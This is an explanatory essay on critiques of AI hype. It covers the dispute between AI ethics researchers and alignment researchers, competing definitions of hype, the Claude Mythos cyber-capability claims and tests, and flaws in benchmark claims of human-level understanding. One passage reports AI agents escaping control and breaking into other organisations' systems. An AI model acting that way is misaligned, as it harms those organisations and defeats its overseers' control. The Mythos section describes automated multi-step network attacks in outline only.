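# Critiques of AI hype: capability claims, human-level AI and the people already affected

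## The critics, the alignment community and the terms of the dispute

AI hype means claims about artificial intelligence that go beyond the evidence. Its best-known critics are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They object both to sales talk about thinking machines and to warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, which most readers would take for caution. In their view, those warnings exaggerate the technology's power as much as the advertising does, and leave out the people AI systems already hurt.

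The argument intensified in September 2026, when WIRED published an interview in which Gebru called talk of extinction a distraction from harms such as autonomous weapons. Researchers who work on keeping advanced AI under control objected at once. Gebru and the critics who agree with her argue that companies exaggerate what their systems can do, and that fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Their opponents argue that developers may build systems nobody can control, and that other harms are no reason to neglect a danger to everyone.

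Neither position depends on how soon human-level AI arrives. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about uncontrollable AI, says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case "isn't about imminence". Gebru objects partly because she thinks extinction stories can hide human accountability, among other things, according to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026).

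### What the words mean

Most of the quarrel concerns *language models*, programs that developers train on text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. A model writes by adding each prediction to the passage and predicting again. In Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI* (2026), the journalist Karen Hao says that developers train these models on the whole English-language internet, plus books and scientific articles, using supercomputers with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Companies usually train the models further to answer requests, which yields chatbots such as ChatGPT. An *agent* is a chatbot that can also use tools, such as a web browser, and work through a task in many steps.

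*Human-level AI*, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, and the companies trying to build it define it differently, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might meet that standard for paid work without understanding anything. Hao says in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* that the concept has no scientific grounding. Even if that is too harsh, a company's claim that AGI is close depends on which definition it is using.

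The term *existential risk* causes more trouble because the two sides use it differently. In the narrow sense, it means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A standard wording, used in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, covers both the annihilation of intelligent life on Earth and a lasting loss of its potential. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that ethicists also call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community.

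Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, used the wide sense in an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and many others are already at risk. Waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world", she argued, implies that the threats these groups face do not matter until then.

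On the journalist Gil Duran's podcast *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he was so worried about AI, and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. By her account, Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human and AI could. Their disagreement is partly about the world, but a good part of it is about what "existential" means. Only the narrow sense, a threat to every human life, is much use for testing a forecast. In the wide sense, AI poses an existential risk if it ruins even one community, and believing that requires no theory of superintelligence.

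*Present harms* are damage that AI systems already do, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination, exploitative work and fake sexual images. Bristow and colleagues dislike the older label, "near-term" harms, because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future and the label can make the people who study them sound short-sighted. Present harms can also be large, as Gebru's example of autonomous weapons shows.

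The *affected communities* are the people who bear these harms. Some work on AI systems, like the workers in Kenya whose exploitation Hao uncovered. Others have the systems used on them, for example by an employer or the police. Hao also reported on communities in Chile that faced attempts to take massive amounts of their fresh water.

The *AI ethics community* consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with present harms, fairness and accountability. The *alignment community* consists of researchers and advocates who try to keep advanced AI within human intentions, and many of them worry about existential risk. Both names are a bit unfair. As Bristow and colleagues remark, concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical position. "AI safety", the other common name for alignment work, wrongly implies that a biased police system is not a safety problem for the people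 arrested because of it.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to differing estimates of how likely people are to build autonomous agents and lose control of them. Alignment researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing. Ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, if they think it possible at all. This difference leads to disagreements about urgency and funding. It also causes some of the hostility, because people who find a danger absurd will wonder why others claim to fear it. The camps also differ in values, so they would still disagree about priorities even if they agreed on the likelihood. Alignment work leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work leans towards putting the worst-off first.

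Some people belong to both communities. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan wrote in *Time* in 2023 that AI poses doomsday risks but that present harms still need discussing. Bristow and colleagues also point to joint efforts, including open letters calling for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes and legal protection for independent AI testers. Others fit neither community. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd. Bender has rejected the idea that the field split in two, in a July 2023 essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical".

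### From the parrots paper to the autumn of 2026

Gebru was already known for a study that found facial recognition had much higher error rates for women of colour than for white men. In 2020, while co-leading Google's Ethical AI team, she wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with Bender and other co-authors. The paper is about the limits and risks of large language models.

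Accounts of Gebru's departure from Google differ. According to the foundation behind the Right Livelihood Award, cited in BOL News' *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award*, Google asked her to retract the paper or take her name off it, and fired her after she refused to do so without certain guarantees. Google said at the time that she had resigned. *Alternativer Nobelpreis*, in the German newspaper taz, gives both versions and adds that more than a thousand Google employees accused the company of discrimination and demanded an explanation. The paper came out in March 2021. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Fortune (2022) described as studying AI from the perspective of the people and places most likely to suffer its harms.

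In March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit backed by Musk, published the pause letter, calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* described the letter as a call for an immediate halt to AI development. The signatories had requested much less, though their language invited that reading. They asked whether humanity should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

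They also cited the Stochastic Parrots paper as evidence of the danger. Its authors objected within days. In a reply through DAIR, they said that the harms of AI are real and present and follow from what people and companies choose to do with automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. One reply, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, grants that AI could contribute to many deaths but warns that a focus on rogue superintelligence might itself do harm by distracting regulators, researchers and the public from problems such as mass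 surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

That June, *Nature*'s editors sided with the critics in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation. They added that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. In August, Hanna and Bender asked readers of *Scientific American* to focus on the harm AI actually does and ignore what they called end-of-humanity hype. They expanded the argument into a book, *The AI Con*, in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued the other side that year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

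The positions had been in place for some time when new points of dispute arose in 2026. In May, Bender told the BBC that company warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Over the summer, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents had escaped control and broken into other organisations' computer systems.

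The break-ins are hard for anyone in the dispute to categorise. They happened to real organisations, which makes them a present harm by any ordinary reading, but alignment researchers took them as a warning of something far worse. When someone on X asked Gebru to debunk one dramatic account of the largest incident, she answered that she had not spent decades in research to waste her time on the Cookie Monster not being real. The account may well have deserved that reply for treating software as a cast of characters, but the reply does not explain the break-in.

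On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next ten years. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* the following evening.

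People confused these two forecasts, but Coxon's runs to about 2030 and Hubinger's to 2036. Marcus published his rebuttal on 10 September under a headline that denies only the earlier date. He was fairer to Coxon than many were. He wrote that Coxon, after about three years at the two companies, could testify to what their staff commonly think, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. That seems right, because Coxon's thread is decent evidence that people at these companies are frightened but much weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

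The critics answered within days. In Jacobin, Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) called extinction a fantasy that distracts from real damage. The news site Zeteo paired an essay by Soares arguing that the threat is real with a sceptical one by Paris Marx, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. On 30 September Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel, for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Right Livelihood, *2026 Announcement*, 2026).

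Trump and a group of technology executives signed voluntary safety standards on 29 September. Two days later, Gebru told the broadcaster Amy Goodman, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), that the industry was marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate itself. In November she told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that this was the "same old" story with more money behind it.

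She made the case most recently to CNN, late in the year. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports her objection that officials who treat AI chiefly as a matter of national security can take decisions about it out of public debate. She argued that discrimination and the concentration of power in a few companies then get less attention. In this version of her argument, competition with China draws attention away from those problems as much as the risk of extinction does.

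### Four claims

Gebru, Bender and Hanna tend to make their case as one piece, and their opponents tend to reject it as one piece. It contains at least four claims:

1. Companies and commentators overstate what AI systems can do.
2. The usual ways of describing those systems demean people.
3. Public discussion keeps affected communities out of view.
4. Talk of catastrophe displaces action on present harms.

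Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Even if the companies do exaggerate wildly, they might frighten legislators into passing rules that also protect people from the faulty systems in use today, and the exaggeration would then have displaced nothing. If the warnings are accurate, the money governments spend on heeding them could still come out of the budget for investigating biased policing.

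AI systems may still be dangerous even if their abilities are overstated. The agents in the largest of the summer's break-ins showed no superhuman intelligence, as The Nation concedes, but they were coordinated and persistent enough to succeed. Gebru calls AI systems "unreliable", and unreliable software can do harm when it has access to other people's computers.

Whether descriptions of AI demean people is a different kind of question, because it concerns respect as well as accuracy. A salesman could exaggerate a model's abilities without insulting anyone, while an engineer could report them accurately and still talk about human beings as if they were slow, expensive software.

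The claim about who stays out of view is partly about whom journalists interview. Bender has lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and Prospect likewise complains that interviewers treat industry insiders with awe and either ignore the critics or label them sceptics. Someone could agree with her about this and also agree with Hinton about the risk.

Displacement is the hardest of the four to establish, and critics differ in how strongly they assert it. Noema writes that a focus on extinction "could distract" people, while Seymour's article contains the unqualified claim that it does. Hardly anyone would deny the weak version, because any topic can distract from any other. The strong version needs evidence that someone would have done more about present harms if there had been less talk of extinction. Alignment researchers have disputed that their cause takes resources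 from work on present harms, and Bristow and colleagues list the competition for money and attention among the questions that researchers could settle with data.

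## What makes a claim about AI hype

The critics' first claim, that companies and commentators overstate what AI can do, depends on what counts as overstating. Most writers treat hype as saying a tool can do something it can't, and their remedy is scrutiny and better public understanding of the technology. In October 2026, three University of Michigan researchers rejected this view in *Deconstructing AI Hype* (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026). They consider the accuracy of the claims irrelevant, and argue that hype does its damage by concentrating power in the AI industry and spreading AI through one sector after another, and that people should respond with organised opposition.

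### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Blix and Glimmer give the plainest version of the accuracy definition in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, though they go on to attack it. They describe hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't, and call this a "lie of exaggeration".

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), Savannah Thais, a data scientist at Columbia University, counts as hype any claim about a system's performance or abilities that lacks support from experiment or rigorous theory. Experiments support a claim only if other people can reproduce them, the results hold outside the original set-up, and the claim is worded exactly. By this standard, a researcher whose model scores well on a multiple-choice test may report the score but may not claim that the model understands language.

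Blix and Glimmer's definition requires hype to be false, but Thais's requires only that it be unsupported, so a claim can be hype in Thais's sense and still turn out to be true.

False claims are the easiest to deal with because someone can test the product and count its errors. The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Thais describes an external audit which found that the tool missed most cases and raised many false alarms, despite the company's claims about its performance.

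A claim made without evidence may still be true. A program that reads scans well at one hospital may or may not do so at the next. Until somebody tests it there, neither a vendor who promises that it will work nor a critic who calls the vendor a liar has grounds for saying so.

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2030, but anyone can examine its basis and the forecaster's record. But people often state forecasts in the present tense, which hides that they are forecasts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of self-driving cars in 2017 that "we can realize this vision right now". Coyne (2026) warns in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a guide for public bodies, that many companies' claims about their current products are really claims about future ones, and rest on a belief that AGI is imminent. She advises buyers to look for independent evaluations and run their own tests before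 they commit.

Warnings of extinction are forecasts too. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna dismiss estimates of the "probability of doom" as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". Their objection is that the forecasts lack support, which is reasonable to argue about but doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong.

Thais places much of the responsibility for AI hype on researchers. They often test systems under tidy laboratory conditions and report predictions without saying how uncertain they are. Their funders expect quick results, which rewards researchers for exaggerating how fast and inventive their work is and for playing down its safety problems. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition test to advertise the result. Researchers' vocabulary also contributes to hype. One paper on a Go-playing program described it as working "without human knowledge",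 although people had designed the whole system. In its narrower technical sense, the phrase meant that the program learned without records of human games, but most newspaper readers would have had no way of knowing that.

Some evidence supports her emphasis on where claims start. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed coverage in three leading American dailies and found it mostly cautious. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. It is hard to measure how much scientific papers oversell their findings. MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype* describes how Jingyi Qiu, a doctoral student, first tried asking a language model to rate how much each paper's abstract overstated its findings, but the method failed.

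Thais calls technical literacy "perhaps the most useful tool" against hype. The editors of a collection of papers on hype made a similar case in Tech Policy Press, complaining that confident misinformation from executives gets in the way of public understanding. But Thais also wants outside audits that don't assume a product works, compulsory disclosure of training data, and the use of existing fraud and consumer law. Chowdhary and colleagues understate her recommendations when they say that the dominant accounts propose literacy as the response to hype.

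### If the hype disappeared

Blix and Glimmer accept that there is plenty of hype and that correcting it matters, but they argue that most of the problems with AI would remain if the hype disappeared. They add that most people who complain about hype know this, but that calling something hype still turns political questions into technical ones.

Blix and Glimmer's best example is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with the government's foreign policy. The software will flag the wrong people, which is a failure if it is judged by accuracy. But they think the department wants more deportations and less speech of a certain kind, and a tool that makes mistakes can deliver both. Each visa holder it wrongly flags is another person the government can deport, and people who can't work out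 what the system flags have a reason to keep quiet about everything.

Blix and Glimmer cite the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil as evidence that the government doesn't mind its mistakes. Immigration agents went to arrest him over a cancelled student visa, learned that he was a permanent resident, and arrested him anyway. That suggests indifference to error, but Blix and Glimmer don't show that software made this mistake, and they don't measure how many people the programme has silenced.

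Bender and Hanna extend the argument to facial recognition and its racially uneven errors. In their view, the errors frighten whole communities and let the police blame an algorithm. The point about blame is less convincing as an account of officers' motives. Bender and Hanna tell the story of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in January 2020, after software matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief. The detectives trusted the match, and acknowledged the error only when Williams held the picture of the thief next to his face. They might not have arrested him if they had known how often such matches are wrong.

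The sepsis tool is a clearer counterexample to Blix and Glimmer's objection. No hospital wants to miss sepsis, so the gap between the sales pitch and the performance is the problem there. The objection holds when the buyer gains from the errors or doesn't care about them, but not when the buyer needs the tool to work.

Their other main case is about pay. A company's announcement that software will soon replace paralegals serves as an advertisement to investors, but paralegals hear it as a threat. If an employer can replace a skilled worker with a cheap program, the worker has less bargaining power, even if the program does worse work. Blix and Glimmer compare such substitutes to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which spread because they were much cheaper, though somewhat worse. They imagine a licensed therapist supervising ten chat windows at once, or junior programmers with a few weeks'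 training earning unskilled wages.

Hype matters little to that part of the argument, because a cheap and mediocre program can undercut people however modestly its maker describes it. The threat of replacement depends much more on hype, since it can hold down pay only while staff believe it, and a union can counter it by showing that the program does the work badly. Threats can also backfire. Thais notes that the prospect of replacement by AI played a central part in the Hollywood writers' strike. Blix and Glimmer give no wage figures, and their statement that cheap AI services "will likely depress wages" is itself a forecast.

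### Hype as a route to power

Someone who accepts Blix and Glimmer's objection could stop talking about hype altogether, as they would like. Chowdhary and colleagues keep the word but criticize hype for a different reason. They define it as "speculative narratives that portray AI as transformative, inevitable, and urgently necessary", and say the industry leads in producing them. They argue that these narratives cause harm through entrenchment, in which money and power collect in AI companies, AI spreads rapidly, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes. For example, a school board that thinks AI is inevitable may discuss which product to buy without ever discussing whether to buy one.

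In the most detailed study along these lines, *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) read the marketing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published for their 2024 and 2025 models. They found long lists of unrelated things. OpenAI's page for GPT-5, for instance, offers both "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk". Example prompts and test scores make every item look like the same kind of thing, a skill that a customer can rent.

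Zhang and colleagues argue that this builds on decades of management talk that describes workers as bundles of marketable skills. They say it makes it harder for people to contest their working conditions, "regardless of whether the claims contained in them are true, false, or hyped up". Their reading of the advertisements is persuasive, but it is weaker evidence of how the advertisements affect people, although they quote a university provost's office that promoted its new AI tools in much the same language.

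On this view, debunking is at best useful preparation. Chowdhary and colleagues want people to undermine the legitimacy of those who spread hype and to build enough collective power to pursue a different course. But one can explain hype by the function it serves without accepting that remedy. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that technology companies benefit from public confusion and fear about AI, yet it also proposes better technical literacy, along with regulation and democratic input.

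Bender and Hanna draw on both accounts. They define hype as the aggrandisement of something that you must buy or invest in early to avoid missing out, and they call AI "a con", a charge of both falsehood and profiteering. HASTAC's *CBR* (2026), a review of their final chapter, describes how they begin with ways to recognise hype and end with strategies for resistance and refusal.

### The claims for Claude Mythos

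On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. It gave a limited group of companies access through Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software. Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Zero-day vulnerabilities are flaws that the software's own developers don't know about. A technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the company had worried most about the model's ability to also turn such flaws into complete attacks.

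Outsiders could check very little of this. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld the details because it thought disclosing them would be irresponsible. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it left everyone else relying on the company's word. Critics also noticed that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate, which measures how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. A tool that finds thousands of real flaws with only a few false alarms would be very valuable, but if it raised a hundred false alarms for each real flaw, someone would have to sort through them all.

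*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports the results of independent tests. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

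A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human professionals roughly 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve* reports that Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The same results produced opposite summaries. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that Mythos was powerful on isolated tasks but struggled with complex chains of attack, while the Institute singled out multi-step attacks as the area of significant improvement. Both summaries are fair, because Mythos failed in seven of ten attempts but succeeded in three, up from none.

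The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. It couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance, particularly at combining the steps of an attack. They don't show whether the thousands of reported flaws are real. Capture-the-flag designers plant the weakness deliberately, and the model either retrieves the hidden text or fails, so the score can't show how many nonexistent flaws it would report in a real browser. The tests also don't settle whether Anthropic was right to hold the model back.

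Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiled the public evidence on Mythos, also mentions the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. That counts against the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do. Two companies can reach the same level at about the same time, and a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence of what either model can do.

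Whether the announcement was hype depends on the definition. Under Blix and Glimmer's, it was hype only if its claims were false, and the Institute's tests didn't show that they were. Under Thais's, the claim about thousands of flaws was hype in April because no outsider could reproduce it, but the claim of a general advance soon had independent support. Under Chowdhary and colleagues' definition, the tests are almost irrelevant, because the announcement presented AI as transformative and urgent and left a private company to decide who could use a powerful tool. Official confirmation would only add to that company's standing.

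### What each definition costs

Critics who base their case on what AI can't do have to keep revising it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, no model had completed Cooling Tower, the Institute's other attack simulation. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that weeks later, in mid-May, a newer version of Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6.

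The Institute also had to shorten its estimate of how long AI's cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they had started a new one. Thais's 2024 remark that language models were "perhaps of limited practical utility" now looks wrong.

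Her definition has held up better. If a company has no evidence for a claim in April, the claim is unsupported in April, even if somebody proves it in June. Critics who define hype as unsupported claims can therefore admit that a model has improved and still criticize the people who said so before they had evidence.

The same standard applies to people who say that AI can't do something. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public arguments about AI, lists AI denial as an exaggerated position alongside hype and doom. Bender (2026) objects to the label in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, writing that the people it targets are neither afraid nor under-informed, but refuse to accept the premises of AI's promoters. That is a good answer from someone who opposes AI because of what it does to workers, but it doesn't help establish whether a model can break into a network.

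The functional definition has the opposite weakness, because it can count an accurate statement as hype. Suppose the Institute's report persuades ministers to buy more AI for cyber defence, so that a true finding by a public body spreads AI and enriches the industry. The word "speculative" in Chowdhary and colleagues' definition might exclude that finding, but then the definition depends on accuracy too. A network administrator deciding whether to work through the night needs to know whether the claim is true, and knowing who profits from it doesn't answer that question.

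It is simpler to ask separately whether a claim goes beyond its evidence and who gains from it. Kotliar (2025), in *Can't stop the hype*, recommends a similar method for scrutinising hype while acknowledging its power. People who organise against AI systems need this scrutiny anyway. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems, found that institutions often begin by denying the harm or obscuring who is responsible. The challengers then have to document what the system did and who was behind it. According to the study, even challengers who win may have to fight again to get the decision enforced.

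## From test scores to claims of understanding and human-level ability

When a company claims that a model understands language or has reached human level, its evidence is usually a score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. The score measures how many of those problems the model got right. Concluding that the model understands language or has reached human level takes several more steps, which critics have examined in some of their most careful work.

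### How a score became a headline

Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, traces one claim from a research paper into the press. The account starts with SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced because models had overtaken the human score on its predecessor, GLUE, in little more than a year. One task gives a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. Others ask yes-or-no questions about a passage, or what a pronoun refers to. The overall score is the average across the eight tasks. People scored an estimated 89.8, and the best model that Wang and colleagues built scored 71.5.

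The SuperGLUE paper described the benchmark as "a more rigorous test of language understanding" and said its tasks should test whether a system can understand and reason about English texts. Bender quotes the description without "more", which removes the comparison with GLUE and makes the claim sound bolder. But even the full wording assumes that a system needs understanding to do well on the benchmark.

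In a blog post on 6 January, Microsoft (2021) reported that its model DeBERTa had scored 89.9 on Wang and colleagues' test, a tenth of a point more than people. It said that a model "needs to understand the causal relationship" to answer one of the cause-and-effect questions correctly. Microsoft thus turned Wang and colleagues' aim for their test into a claim about what the software did. It called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", although it conceded in the next sentence that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level.

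Bender cites a Neowin press report, *Microsoft's AI model has outperformed humans in natural language understanding*. The article quotes Microsoft's concession in full, but the headline contradicts it. HotHardware's headline, *Microsoft AI Surpasses Humans In Natural Language Understanding With SuperGLUE Benchmark*, makes the same claim but names the test.

Other coverage was better. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* also reported the concession and warned that SuperGLUE was an imperfect and incomplete test of language ability. Sam Bowman, one of its creators, told VentureBeat there was no reason to expect the benchmark to detect much further progress. Bender mentions neither this article nor Microsoft's concession, so her account makes the exaggeration look more uniform than it was. But she is right about the headlines, which are all that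 many people read.

### What the human score measured

The people DeBERTa surpassed were mostly crowdworkers, paid to answer questions online. Wang and colleagues took the estimates of human performance for four of the eight tasks from other researchers' work. For three of the remaining tasks, including the yes-or-no questions, they gave a random sample of 100 questions to five workers each and counted the majority answer, while the models had to answer the whole test.

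The margin was too small to mean much. If the workers had answered one more of their 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, their score on that task would have risen by one point and their overall average by an eighth of a point, about enough to erase DeBERTa's lead. A score of 89 per cent on 100 random questions has a standard error of about three points, so a different sample could easily have changed it by more than one point.

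Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, list further problems with the comparison. Different researchers had measured the human scores in different ways, as five of the tasks show:

| Task | People's score | Who answered | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 89.0 | Five crowdworkers per question, majority vote | $23.75 |
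| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 93.6 | Five crowdworkers per question, majority vote | $17 |
| Missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) | 91.7 | 2,257 crowdworkers | $3.60 |
| Questions on a paragraph (MultiRC) | 81.8 | Four native speakers, majority vote | Unknown |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 80.0 | Non-experts, average of four sets | Unknown |

Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may help explain why people did so much worse than models on the news stories. They also found mistakes in the official answers. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it's bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes, so anyone who understood the passage would lose the point.

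The choice of tasks also affected the comparison, though in people's favour. Wang and colleagues left out several tasks because their model already did better than people or came too close to their scores. On one test of paraphrases, for example, the model scored 91.9 per cent and people scored 84. The gap of nearly 20 points in 2019 therefore came partly from picking tasks that models were bad at, and closing it is weaker evidence about human ability than it seems.

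Declerck and colleagues mention another result that casts doubt on whether SuperGLUE measured understanding. On the cause-and-effect questions, the specialised models scored about 99 per cent and people scored 100. ChatGPT, which wasn't trained specifically for the task, scored 58, when guessing would have got about 50. Yet ChatGPT could hold a conversation and summarise a report, which the specialised models couldn't. Perhaps the researchers who tested it asked the questions badly. If not, the benchmark rewarded training for its tasks more than general skill with language.

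### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is named after. A bathroom scale that gives consistent readings is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of height. Bender worries that a program may match a person's score on a task without using the ability that people use to do it. Suppose the correct answers in a reading test tend to be the shorter ones. A program could learn to pick the shorter answer without using the passage, and its score would look like evidence of reading comprehension.

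In 2021 Bender and Hanna joined Deborah Raji and two other researchers in criticizing benchmarks of "general" ability. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

Part of their argument is that every dataset is finite and comes from a particular context. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, drew 45 per cent of its images from the United States and about 1 per cent each from China and India. SuperGLUE covers only English.

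They also object that benchmark designers pick tasks for convenience instead of working from a theory of the ability they want to measure. Wang and colleagues, for example, asked other researchers to suggest tasks, received about 30 suggestions, and rejected many for reasons such as licensing or an awkward format.

Averaging scores across tasks also hides whether a system is accurate enough for each one. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. Getting 80 per cent right may be good enough for identifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom might want 99 per cent.

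Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset, however large, can measure general ability. They recommend testing specific tasks and using other methods, such as studying the errors systems make.

The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. All tests are finite. A driving test covers only a few streets, but we let people who pass it drive anywhere because experience has shown that the skill carries over. Researchers could check in the same way whether a benchmark score predicts success at work it doesn't include. Until they do, Raji and colleagues are right that a high score on a convenient collection of tasks is poor evidence of general ability.

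### The octopus

A better test might answer Raji and colleagues' criticism, but it wouldn't answer the objection in Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* argues that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning", where "a priori" means that we can know this without an experiment.

They make the point with a story, retold in Weil's *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it starts answering in B's place, and A doesn't notice. One day A writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't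 help.

Bender's slides for a talk, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, add an exchange in which the octopus succeeds. A announces a coconut catapult, and the octopus replies, "Cool idea! Great job!", which would suit almost any invention. For the bear attack, Bender used lines produced by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, including "You're not going to get away with this!"

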